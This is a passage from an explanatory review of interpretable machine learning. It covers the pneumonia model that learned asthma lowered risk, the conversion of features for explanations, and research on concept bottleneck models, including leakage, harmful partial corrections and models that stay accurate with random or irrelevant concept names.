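A feature can also match its concept and still mislead. In the 1990s, a large US project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one method learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below that of other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule might have sent home people who urgently needed that treatment.

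Some invented numbers show how this can reverse the sign of a weight. Suppose pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma, 20% of asthmatics who receive ordinary care and 5% of asthmatics in intensive care. Many risk models add up contributions to the log-odds of death, ln[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the probability of death. If every asthmatic in the data went to intensive care, the contribution of asthma is

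ln(0.05/0.95) − ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.944 + 2.197 = −0.747.

If they had all received ordinary care, it would have been

ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.10/0.90) = −1.386 + 2.197 = +0.811.

The "asthma" column picks out the same patients in both calculations.

The asthma feature meets the standards discussed so far. Doctors understand it, have good reason to think it relevant, and can assume that it mostly identifies the right patients. The attribution also correctly describes what the model does. But it would be a mistake to read the weight as the effect of asthma alone, because it also reflects the care that asthmatics received. Lipton's vaccination example likewise involves a clear feature with a misleading weight.

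Whether the weight needs correcting depends on how people will use the model. Caruana (2022) notes in lecture slides that the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, whereas a doctor needs to know what would happen to a patient without that care.

The feature's clear meaning did help people find the problem. A doctor can see that a negative weight on "asthma" is suspicious, but would have no grounds for objecting to a negative weight on "x12". The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers still decided not to use the networks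 on patients. The networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model to data on 14,199 of these patients that adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that patients with those two conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can repair such a model by setting asthma's contribution to zero or making it positive. The expert would have to use medical knowledge to choose the size of a positive contribution, because most asthmatics in the data had received intensive care.

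Caruana and colleagues' model also had a "heart rate" feature that, for most patients, recorded a decision by staff rather than a heart rate. Its value was 0 for 91% of patients, because hospitals had entered 0 when nobody measured the rate or when staff assumed it was normal. The data had no values between 40 and 120, a range that includes almost every healthy adult. The researchers discovered the problem only because the feature's curve had a strange shape.

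### Converting features back

Zytek and colleagues advise undoing a model's data preparation, which requires several kinds of conversion. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents software that does much of this automatically. A public dataset about patches of forest in Colorado illustrates the main conversions.

Rescaling is the easiest change to undo. A model might store a patch's elevation as 0.784, meaning 0.784 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying by the standard deviation (about 280 metres) and adding the average (about 2,960 metres) gives roughly 3,180 metres. The attribution stays the same because only the displayed value changes.

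Categories are harder to present clearly because many models accept only numbers. Engineers replace a category such as "wilderness area" with a true-or-false column for each area, which is called one-hot encoding. With four areas, the reader sees four attributions, three of them for areas that do not contain the patch of land. The usual fix is to add up the four attributions and show the total beside a single feature, "wilderness area: Rawah". The team did the same with the age bands in the child-welfare tool.

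However, *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) calls adding up SHAP values in this way "generally not justified and false". Suppose a loan model gives a score of 1 if "salaried" is true, "self-employed" is false and "high income" is true, and 0 otherwise. SHAP compares an applicant who meets all three conditions with a self-employed person on a low income, who meets none. All three conditions are necessary, so each gets a third of the credit, and the two employment columns add up to 2/3. If type of employment were a single feature, there would be only two conditions, and each would get 1/2.

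*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) recommends the Owen value instead, a variant of the calculation that treats the columns of one category as a group. The problem arises only when columns interact. In a model that adds up its columns, such as the linear child-welfare model, the usual version of SHAP gives the same total either way.

Designers can group numbers into ranges that mean something to the reader. Ranges of equal width, such as 2,525 to 3,192 metres, are convenient for a model, but an ecologist would prefer zones such as "foothills" and "subalpine". The child-welfare screeners relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager. But Hwang and colleagues warn that grouping can change SHAP attributions and hide discrimination. Combining features can also hide discrimination. In an example from Zytek and colleagues, a developer includes race in a feature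 called "socioeconomic factors" to conceal that a model predicts reoffending partly from race.

Imputed values, which software fills in where data are missing, should be marked. Experts who monitored satellites were confused when a display did not distinguish imputed values from real measurements. A mark in the pneumonia data could have shown that a heart rate of 0 was not a measurement.

An explanation can link a feature to the raw data. Cheng and colleagues recorded how their software computed each feature, so that a clinician could go from "trend of pulse" to the pulse readings and see which periods had influenced it most. This record is also useful when a conversion cannot be reversed. For example, a clinician cannot tell from the attribution of an average how much each reading contributed.

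Zytek and colleagues tested converted explanations on 94 people, using models that predicted Californian house prices and students' exam results. Each participant saw converted explanations for one model and unconverted ones for the other, and rated their usefulness from 1 to 5.

| Participants | Converted | Unconverted |
|---|---|---|
| Little experience with data, no work in real estate | 3.06 | 2.40 |
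| More experience with data, no work in real estate | 2.73 | 3.01 |
| Real-estate workers (house prices only) | 2.88 | 2.72 |

The conversions helped the people they were designed for, but people with more data experience gave them lower ratings. One participant's question about an unconverted version, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?", suggests why novices struggled. Participants criticised the model itself in seven comments when the features were converted, and in only one when they were not. One person, for example, thought median income had too much influence on the predicted price. Seven comments are not much evidence, but they suggest the same benefit that doctors got from a readable asthma feature.

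Some real-estate workers misunderstood even the converted features. Each row of the data described a block of houses, as the instructions said, but one participant wondered why a home would have 190 bedrooms. Another took "number of households" to mean the households sharing a single home. Both were reading the words as their profession normally uses them.

### The cost in accuracy

Developers can train the model only on features that people understand, instead of converting features afterwards. Zewe quotes Zytek as saying that the loss of performance was "almost negligible" when the team did this with the child-welfare model. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to know how far to trust this claim.

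Medical experts in the pneumonia project had divided continuous measurements into clinically meaningful ranges, such as ages 40 to 54. Caruana and colleagues found that training the additive model on these ranges instead of the original numbers lowered its AUC by only about 0.01.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They asked people to rate how understandable the features were in two public datasets, used to predict which customers would leave a telephone company and who smokes. For each dataset, they trained one random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable of the eight or nine most informative. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two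 classes, barely differed. For customers, it was 75.35% with the most informative features and 75.25% with the understandable ones. For smokers, it was 75.40% and 75.54%.

This supports Zytek's remark only in part, because both versions were limited to five features. Random forests trained on all the features had an average balanced accuracy of 73.3% for customers but 83.1% for smokers. The settings differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but limiting the smoking model to five features may have reduced accuracy far more than choosing understandable ones. The gain in understandability was also modest, at 0.20 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale.

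Rossberg and colleagues then showed users explanations from both versions. When 60 people chose which of two explanations they understood better, they picked the one with more understandable features with an estimated probability of 64.5% for the customer data and about 71.5% for the smoking data. When another 59 people rated the explanations separately, on a scale from 10 to 50, the ratings differed by only 1.03 and 0.08 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. People seem to notice more familiar features when they can compare explanations, but there is little sign that these features make an explanation seem much better when people see it alone. Neither test measured whether people understood the model's decisions more accurately.

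The understandable version of the smoking model used age and weight instead of two blood measurements, and both versions used height. Anyone can understand an explanation that cites height as a reason for predicting that someone smokes, but like the screener puzzled by missing dates of birth, they may not see what the feature has to do with the outcome.

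## Do models trained on labelled concepts learn those concepts?

Unlike a table, a photograph has no named columns, so designers who want an image model to use named features must train it to produce them. Usually, people label each training image with the concepts it shows as well as the correct answer. If those labels are right, any mismatch between a feature and its concept must come from what the model learns.

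### How concept bottleneck models work

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. An encoder *g* maps the input *x* to a list of scores, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*), one for each concept. A predictor *f* then maps the scores to the answer, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*). The predictor receives only the scores, not *x*. To turn an ordinary network into such a model, engineers resize one layer to have one unit per concept and train each unit to match that concept's labels.

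Koh and colleagues built models for two tasks. One was to grade knee arthritis from 36,369 x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify bird species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species that has since become a standard test for these models. Its concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as having a black wing or a hooked beak. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were annotated as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", even if its wings were out of view. All birds of a species therefore have the same concept labels.

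Joint training, one of three ways to train the two parts, minimises the error on the answer plus *λ* times the error on the concepts. A small *λ* therefore lets the scores differ more from the concept labels if that improves the answer.

| Training | What the predictor learns from | Species errors on CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concept labels | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The scores of an encoder trained beforehand | 24.3% |
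| Joint | The scores of an encoder trained at the same time | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% |

All three versions got about 3% of the concept labels wrong, with an average F1 of about 0.92. When Koh and colleagues predicted the same concepts from an ordinary network's activations, the average F1 was 0.77. Training on concept labels helps a model predict them.

### Correcting a concept

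The design also allows test-time intervention, in which a user replaces a concept score with the true value and the predictor recomputes its answer. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can set the bone spur score to "absent". In simulations on the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

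Recent models gain more from each correction. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) presents a model that also updates related concepts, so confirming a black crown raises the score for a black throat. Five corrections raised its accuracy on CUB from 72.4% to 96.9%, compared with a rise from 67.3% to 76.8% for a model that treated the concepts as independent. These figures are optimistic because the "true" concept values in CUB describe the species rather than the individual bird. Koh and colleagues called their own CUB results optimistic for this reason, and because they assumed that experts never make mistakes.

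A successful intervention shows that the predictor uses a score in roughly the right way, which is close to what Freiesleben calls a functional role. But the intervention bypasses the encoder, so it cannot show whether the "wing colour" score responds to the colour of the wing. Koh and colleagues likewise say that they change the model's value for a concept, not the concept in reality.

### Hiding the relevant part of the picture

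Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score, gave early evidence that a model can score a concept accurately without relying on the concept itself. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made such maps in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), using CUB images for which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps, and that a model could score a body part that was not visible in the image. However, Margeloiu and colleagues warned that existing saliency methods might be poorly suited to these models.

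In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test. They painted over either the body part that a concept refers to or an unrelated part, and measured how far the concept's score moved on a scale from 0 to 1. On CUB, hiding the relevant part moved the score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part moved it by 0.107. In one example, the model still predicted the colour of a bird's tail when the tail was hidden, apparently by using the head and body. Sokol and Flach showed that the fill colour can affect such tests, but Raman and colleagues confirmed their result with an average colour instead of black.

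The majority vote probably explains much of this. Since all birds of a species have the same labels, a network that recognises the species from any clue can get all 112 concepts right. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) warns against concluding from such data that these models cannot learn a concept from the right part of an image, and calls for tests on datasets that label each image separately. Raman and colleagues ran tests on one such dataset, COCO, which labels the objects in images of everyday scenes. Hiding the relevant object changed the score by 0.144, and hiding another object changed it by 0.095. The difference is clearer than on CUB, but hiding an irrelevant object still had about two-thirds of the effect of hiding the relevant one.

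Raman and colleagues also drew simple pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so no shape could help predict another. A seven-layer network predicted every concept perfectly. Hiding the shape relevant to a concept changed the concept's score by 0.500, while hiding another shape changed it by 0.052, so the network mostly relied on the right part of the picture. A computer search for the most disruptive change to the other pixels could still change the score by the full 1.0. Raman and colleagues count this as a failure, and it is one if an attacker might alter the image. But such a search can produce images unlike any the model would normally receive, so the result from hiding shapes is a better guide to ordinary use.

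In all three datasets, scores depended less on the rest of the picture when training included more combinations of concepts. Koh and colleagues found a related benefit of varied training data when they pasted each bird species onto its own type of background, such as forest paths, and then reassigned the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, while the bottleneck models did so 48% to 50% of the time. Many species share each concept, so the concepts had appeared on many backgrounds during training.

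### Extra information in a score

A score can also contain information beyond its concept. Margeloiu and colleagues trained arthritis models with a one-concept bottleneck. With joint training, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. A predictor given the true value of the same concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The score could only be more predictive than the true value if it included other information about the answer. With independent or sequential training, the errors were much closer to those of the true-value predictor, so Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the solution.

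Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can carry information beyond their concepts even when the encoder is trained separately. They tested whether a model could tell if a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and a predictor that knew only those concepts should have been right 50% of the time. They trained the encoder first, without odd or even labels. A predictor then trained on the encoder's scores was right 69% of the time. The scores varied slightly with the main differences in the digits' shapes, and this variation helped the predictor distinguish odd from even.

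The problem gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three random numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only the first two numbers. Those two determine the answer when they have the same sign; otherwise, it depends on the third. The best possible AUC from the two true concepts is therefore 0.875. A jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent.

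### Measuring leakage

This extra information is the leakage described earlier. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of it using mutual information. Let *C*ᵢ be the true value of concept *i*, *Ĉ*ᵢ the model's representation of it, and *Y* the answer. Task leakage occurs when

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*),

and leakage between concepts *i* and *j* occurs when

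*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ).

For example, suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common species, both of which are striped. Identifying the species takes 1 bit of information. The true concept "striped" provides 0 bits because it has the same value for every animal. But if the model always gives one species a stripes score of 0.9 and the other 0.7, the score identifies the species and so provides the full 1 bit. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model's concept accuracy is still 100%. Its explanation would attribute the prediction to stripes, even though both species have them.

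Correcting the scores in this example would make the model less accurate. The true value is 1 for both species, so the predictor would get the same input for every animal and be right only half the time. Rounding each score to yes or no would have the same effect.

Benchmarks usually report task leakage as a share of the total uncertainty about the answer:

max(0, [*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) − *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)] ÷ *H*(*Y*)),

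where *H*(*Y*) is that uncertainty. In the two-species example this is (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, the highest possible value. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) and *CBM-Bench* (2026) both use this formula, and *CBM-Bench* averages it over the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports averages of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.108 for a version that represents each concept with a probability distribution over vectors.

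A model can have a low leakage value without using its concepts to make predictions. The lowest value in *Measuring What Matters*, 0.002, came from a model that predicts the answer directly from the image rather than from its concept scores.

The formula also compares only the amount of information, not its content. Suppose there are four equally common species, one for each combination of coat (striped or plain) and habitat (grassland or forest). Knowing whether an animal is striped gives 1 bit about its species, and so does knowing whether it lives on grassland. A "stripes" score that tracked grassland instead would therefore have no task leakage. Its accuracy on stripes would be only 50%, which would reveal the problem, so researchers need to check leakage and concept accuracy together.

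The formula also does not show where any extra information comes from. In the two-species example, the scores of 0.9 and 0.7 might reflect the surrounding grass or bolder stripes on one of the species. If they reflect bolder stripes, they are more informative than the yes-or-no label but still about stripes, and many readers would not object to that.

### Can leakage be harmless?

Most researchers who work on these models treat leakage as a defect. They argue that it makes interventions unreliable, because correcting a score can erase other information that the predictor relied on. They also argue that it prevents users from working out from the scores how the model reached its answer. Some add that leakage helps a model exploit accidental patterns that fail in new conditions. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but sees it as a general problem with neural networks.

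The defence of leakage begins with the incompleteness of most concept lists. A model needs a concept like "scales" to recognise reptiles, but experts cannot foresee every concept a task will require, and labelling them all is expensive. When the list is incomplete, the image *X* contains information about the answer *Y* that the listed concepts *C* lack, which is written *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*) > 0. A model limited to those concepts cannot use this information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that it is better to let the information through in a controlled way, and calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both assume that the representation of each concept splits into a part for the concept itself, *C̄*ᵢ, and a remainder, *R*ᵢ.

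- **Sufficiency:** *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*). The remainders together contain all the information about the answer that is in the image but missing from the listed concepts.
- **Localization:** *I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ), where −*i* means all the concepts except *i*. Given everything else in the representation, the concept part adds as much information about the answer as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

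For the two striped species, the stripe score of 0.9 or 0.7 also encodes the species, so correcting it destroys that information. If the model scored both species 1 for stripes and recorded the difference between them in a separate unit, correcting the stripe score would leave the species information intact.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

*L*ᵢₙₜ = the average error on the answer when every listed concept is set to its true value.

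The model then has to answer well after a user has corrected all its concepts. Under certain assumptions, minimising this term is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. Localization is hard to optimise directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it to follow because training tends to favour simple solutions, and using a concept where the corrections appear is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In support of this, a network trained with the term, but not directly on concept labels, came to represent the concepts in the units that the corrections changed. Its average concept ROC-AUC (the AUC used earlier, as a percentage) was 80.8%, where chance is 50%.

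The main test used only 22 of the CUB concepts. The leaky model had 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled ones, and was trained with the new term. The non-leaky model had only the concept units and used independent training.

| | Leaky model | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept ROC-AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The leaky model also benefited more from interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each model's predictor gave to each species. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the new term shared 2.0 with the non-leaky one. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that common measures do not show that a well-trained leaky model is less interpretable, and that claims to the contrary are unfalsifiable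 until critics define what they mean.

### What these measures leave open

The test is strong evidence that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs other information to be accurate, but much weaker evidence about what the scores mean. A network can achieve a high ROC-AUC on the concepts just by recognising the species. Raman and colleagues' model predicted the colour of a hidden tail, and no measure of agreement with the labels would count that as an error.

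Similarly, shared weights show that both predictors give importance to a unit called "striped breast", but not that the unit responds to the same thing in both models. A list of the five largest weights also leaves out the combined effect of the smaller ones. If five named concepts contributed 2 points each to a species' score and 500 unlabelled units contributed 0.05 each, the named concepts would add 10 points and the unlabelled units 25.

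It is fair to demand a falsifiable definition, and Marconato and colleagues' definition of alignment is already falsifiable, because it predicts how a score will change when someone edits the picture. Hiding body parts is a rough test of such a prediction, and editing the colour of a wing would be a better one.

When the extra information is in separate units, an explanation can accurately report how much of the prediction came from named concepts and how much from unlabelled units, but it will credit any extra information inside the stripes score to stripes. The leaky model in the test had separate units, so its success does not justify leakage in named scores. Separate units also may not keep extra information out of the named scores. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to their three-number model, the unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes contained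 information about the other two. The new term might have helped, but they trained without it.

### Correcting only some concepts

The new training term covers the case in which a user corrects every concept, but few users would check hundreds of them. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, examine what happens when users correct only some. They call a set of corrections harmful if it makes the average error higher than it was before any correction. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding exactly.

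Accurately correcting a concept can make a model's answer worse. Suppose the answer depends on a named concept and an unnamed property, each equally likely to be present or absent. The answer is 0 if both are absent, 1 if both are present, 100 if only the unnamed property is present and 101 if only the concept is. In 1% of images, the encoder gets both wrong. The two mistakes nearly cancel out. For example, the encoder mistakes an image with neither for one with both, and the answer is off by only 1. If a user then corrects the concept but cannot change the unnamed property, the answer is off by 100. The average squared error over all images rises from about 0.01 to about 100. Localization holds exactly in this example, and sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits.

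Verghese and colleagues looked for such harm on CUB, this time with separate concept labels for each image. They drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained models on each, and simulated a user correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the error on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the error rose above its starting level at some point. The harm was greater when the list described the species less completely.

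They then added a second term, which penalises the model during training whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. This reduced the share of harmful sequences, which counts any increase however small, to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. The worst increase in a model's average error fell by 93%, from 0.0054 to 0.0004. The second term therefore makes the harm much smaller, but a user who corrects a few concepts still has no guarantee of a better answer.

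### Shuffling the concept labels

Another way to test whether a model depends on the meaning of its concepts is to remove that meaning. Park randomly reassigned the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a whale might get the labels of a bicycle, and retrained several models. The labels then had no connection with the images or the answers, so a model whose predictions depend on what its concepts mean should do no better than chance.

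The test used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, where random guessing is right 1% of the time. A "hard" concept bottleneck model, whose predictor receives only yes-or-no concept values, scored 1.0%. A label-free model, which takes its concept names from a language model and gives each concept a continuous score based on the similarity of images and texts, scored 65.3%. It had scored 64.8% with the real concepts, so its accuracy did not depend on them. Its predictor received 892 continuous scores and could evidently identify the categories from them, whatever the scores were supposed to represent.

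With the real labels, the hard model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1% when it received the true value of every concept. The label-free model's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2% after 50 concept corrections.

Shuffling the labels is an extreme test, because a model can then be accurate only through leakage. It shows how much a design can leak, which may be more than it leaks when the labels are useful. A model can also pass the test without its concepts matching the human ones. For example, a hard model could infer the colour of a bird's tail from its head and output a simple "yes", and it would still score at chance with shuffled labels. Yes-or-no values can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the data.

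### Encoders that people can read

All these tests are attempts to infer what an encoder has learned from how it behaves. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) instead proposed making the encoder readable, on the grounds that a neural network's version of a concept may differ from the user's without the user being able to tell.

Their method is for data such as medical records, where each patient's record contains some of a large set of codes for diagnoses and drugs. A concept is a list of codes, and a patient has the concept if their record contains at least one of them. To define "anxiety", a clinician starts with one obvious code, such as generalized anxiety. The software then proposes other codes that would improve the model's predictions, and the clinician accepts or rejects each one. The clinician might accept the drug lorazepam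 but reject "other insomnia", even if including it would make the model more accurate. This review prevents codes from being added to the concept just because they improve predictions.

Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method only with simulated users. On real prediction problems, it recovered the intended concepts with much less feedback than methods that ask users to label individual cases, and its predictions were about as accurate. But it requires inputs that already mean something to the user, such as diagnosis codes, so it would not work for the pixels of a photograph.

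## Does it matter which words name the concepts?

Few datasets have human labels for every concept in every image, so many recent concept bottleneck models don't use such labels. Instead, a language model writes the list of concepts, and a vision-language model scores each image against each phrase on the list. Vision-language models such as CLIP turn images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and give matching images and texts similar embeddings. An image's score for "black-and-white striped fur" is the similarity between its embedding and the embedding of that phrase.

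### Concepts without human labels

An early example is LaBo, from *Language in a Bottle* by Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022). They prompted the language model GPT-3 with requests such as "describe what the axolotl looks like", collected 500 sentences per class, split them into short phrases and deleted the class names. An algorithm then chose about 50 phrases per class, preferring ones that CLIP associated with few classes and that together covered varied information. A linear classifier learned to predict the class from CLIP's scores for how well the image matched each phrase. With all the training images, LaBo's accuracy averaged 85.7% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.4% for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image embeddings. With only one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4%, compared with 51.7% for the other classifier.

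The method in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also takes its concepts from GPT-3, but it can explain networks other than CLIP. It trains a linear layer on the network's output to imitate CLIP's scores, then trains a sparse linear classifier, in which most weights are zero, on the imitated scores. The paper recommends using human labels, where they exist, for specialised fields such as medicine, because CLIP may perform poorly there.

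Neither method requires anyone to check the scores against the images. High accuracy doesn't necessarily show that the concepts are good, even though every prediction has to pass through them.

### Random strings and Roman law

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. They replaced the concepts with 2,500 random strings, such as "hboxpfschan", and separately with words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "magistrate" and "mancipatio". Models with linear layers, like the label-free one, still classified more than 85% of the photographs correctly.

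*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) had already found that random descriptions worked as well as GPT-written ones in a simpler setting, where CLIP classified images without further training.

### Why the names drop out

Let *z* be the list of *d* numbers that a network produces for an image. The concept layer multiplies *z* by a matrix *A*, which has one row for each of the *k* concepts. The classifier multiplies the resulting scores by a second matrix, *B*. Leaving out constants, the class scores are

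*B*(*Az*) = (*BA*)*z* = *Wz*, where *W* = *BA*.

The two layers therefore do the work of a single linear layer applied directly to the network's output.

Suppose an ordinary linear classifier *W* works well without concepts. If *A* has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others, the concept scores preserve everything in *z*. The matrix *A*⁺ = (*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ then reverses the concept layer, because *A*⁺*A* is the identity matrix. Setting *B* = *WA*⁺ gives *BA* = *W*, so the bottleneck model makes the same predictions as the ordinary classifier, whatever the rows of *A* are called.

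For example, suppose a network outputs two numbers and the best zebra score is 3*z*₁ + *z*₂. Let the concept "mancipatio" have the score *z*₁ + *z*₂ and "magistrate" the score *z*₁ − *z*₂. Then

2 × mancipatio + 1 × magistrate = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂) + (*z*₁ − *z*₂) = 3*z*₁ + *z*₂.

The model recognises zebras as well as before, but its explanation cites Roman law as the reason for identifying them. As with the bank's two descriptions of an applicant, the predictions are no basis for preferring one set of features to the other.

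The two layers merge exactly into one whenever nothing non-linear comes between them. Recovering every possible linear classifier also requires at least *d* concepts, full column rank and a free choice of weights in *B*. A long list of concepts does not guarantee full rank. If the network outputs 2,048 numbers but the vision-language model's embeddings have only 512, the linear layer that best approximates the vision-language model's scores has a rank of at most 512, however many phrases there are. Recovery was incomplete in Tapli and colleagues' experiments, where a linear bottleneck with relevant concepts reached 87.96%, compared with 91.30% for a classifier trained directly on the network's output. Penalties on large weights may explain part of the difference.

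With fewer than *d* concepts, the recovery is only approximate. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a bound for a concept layer filled with random numbers. If a class score is *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*, the average squared error of the best reconstruction from *k* random concepts is at most

*λ*(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖² when *k* < *d*, and 0 when *k* ≥ *d*.

Here *λ* is the largest variance of *z* in any direction, and ‖*w*‖² is the squared length of *w*. The bound falls steadily as *k* grows because *k* random directions capture, on average, a share *k*/*d* of that squared length. With 512 outputs and 384 meaningless concepts, the bound is a quarter of its value with no concepts. Adding meaningless concepts can therefore make a model more accurate.

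### Using only a few concepts per class

The proof assumes that each class can draw on every concept. Sparsity removes that freedom. If a class may use only five concepts, its row of *W* must be a combination of five rows of *A*, and five random rows seldom combine into a good classifier. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at a fixed "number of effective concepts", the average number of non-zero weights per class. With five, the accuracies were:

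| Dataset | Random concept layer | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB (birds) | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, using a network trained on these birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

VLG-CBM is their own model. It gets its concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around whatever part of an image matches a phrase.

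Sparsity usually separates real concepts from random ones, but in the last row random concepts beat the label-free model by 15 points. The underlying network had already learned to tell these species apart, so a few arbitrary mixtures of its outputs were probably enough to identify most of them. A sparse model can therefore be accurate without meaningful concepts if its underlying network can already distinguish the classes.

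Sparsity more certainly improves short explanations. Many explanations list only the five most influential concepts. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's. These models had no limit on the number of concepts, so a list of five left out much of what determined their answers. Only 0.12% of predictions changed for VLG-CBM, which was trained to use about five concepts.

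VLG-CBM's labels have a different weakness, which *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) identifies as a source of leakage. The detector looks only for concepts the language model listed for the image's class. If the list for zebras includes "striped coat" and the list for tigers does not, the detector never checks tigers for stripes, so every tiger gets the label "no striped coat". The labels then partly record the image's class.

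### A non-linear concept layer

Tapli and colleagues propose making the concept layer non-linear to stop the two layers from merging. Their concept layer has two linear steps with a function between them that replaces negative numbers with zero. With this change, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points.

The repair lowers accuracy from 87.96% to 82.27% even when the concepts are relevant. Training the final classifier to imitate one that uses no concepts brings accuracy back up to 85.56%.

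The 25-point drop shows that the choice of words now affects accuracy. But with random strings the model is right more than half the time, compared with 1% for guessing, so most of its accuracy still does not depend on meaningful names.

A bypass is also still possible in principle with the non-linear layer. The layer is trained to match the vision-language model's scores, which are a linear function of that model's image embedding. If it matched them perfectly, and the phrases were numerous and varied enough, the classifier could recover any linear classifier on *that* embedding, by the same algebra as before. The drop therefore probably reflects how hard the scores for random strings are to learn or use. Training the model to imitate a concept-free classifier may also lead it to bypass its concepts, and Tapli and colleagues say that models trained this way need further checks for leakage.

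### Measuring relevance before training

Tapli and colleagues also offer a way to assess a list of concepts before training a model. They reason that, if the list suits the images, each image should match a few phrases strongly instead of matching many about equally. For each image, they standardise the vision-language model's scores, keep the 100 highest and convert these into shares that add up to 1:

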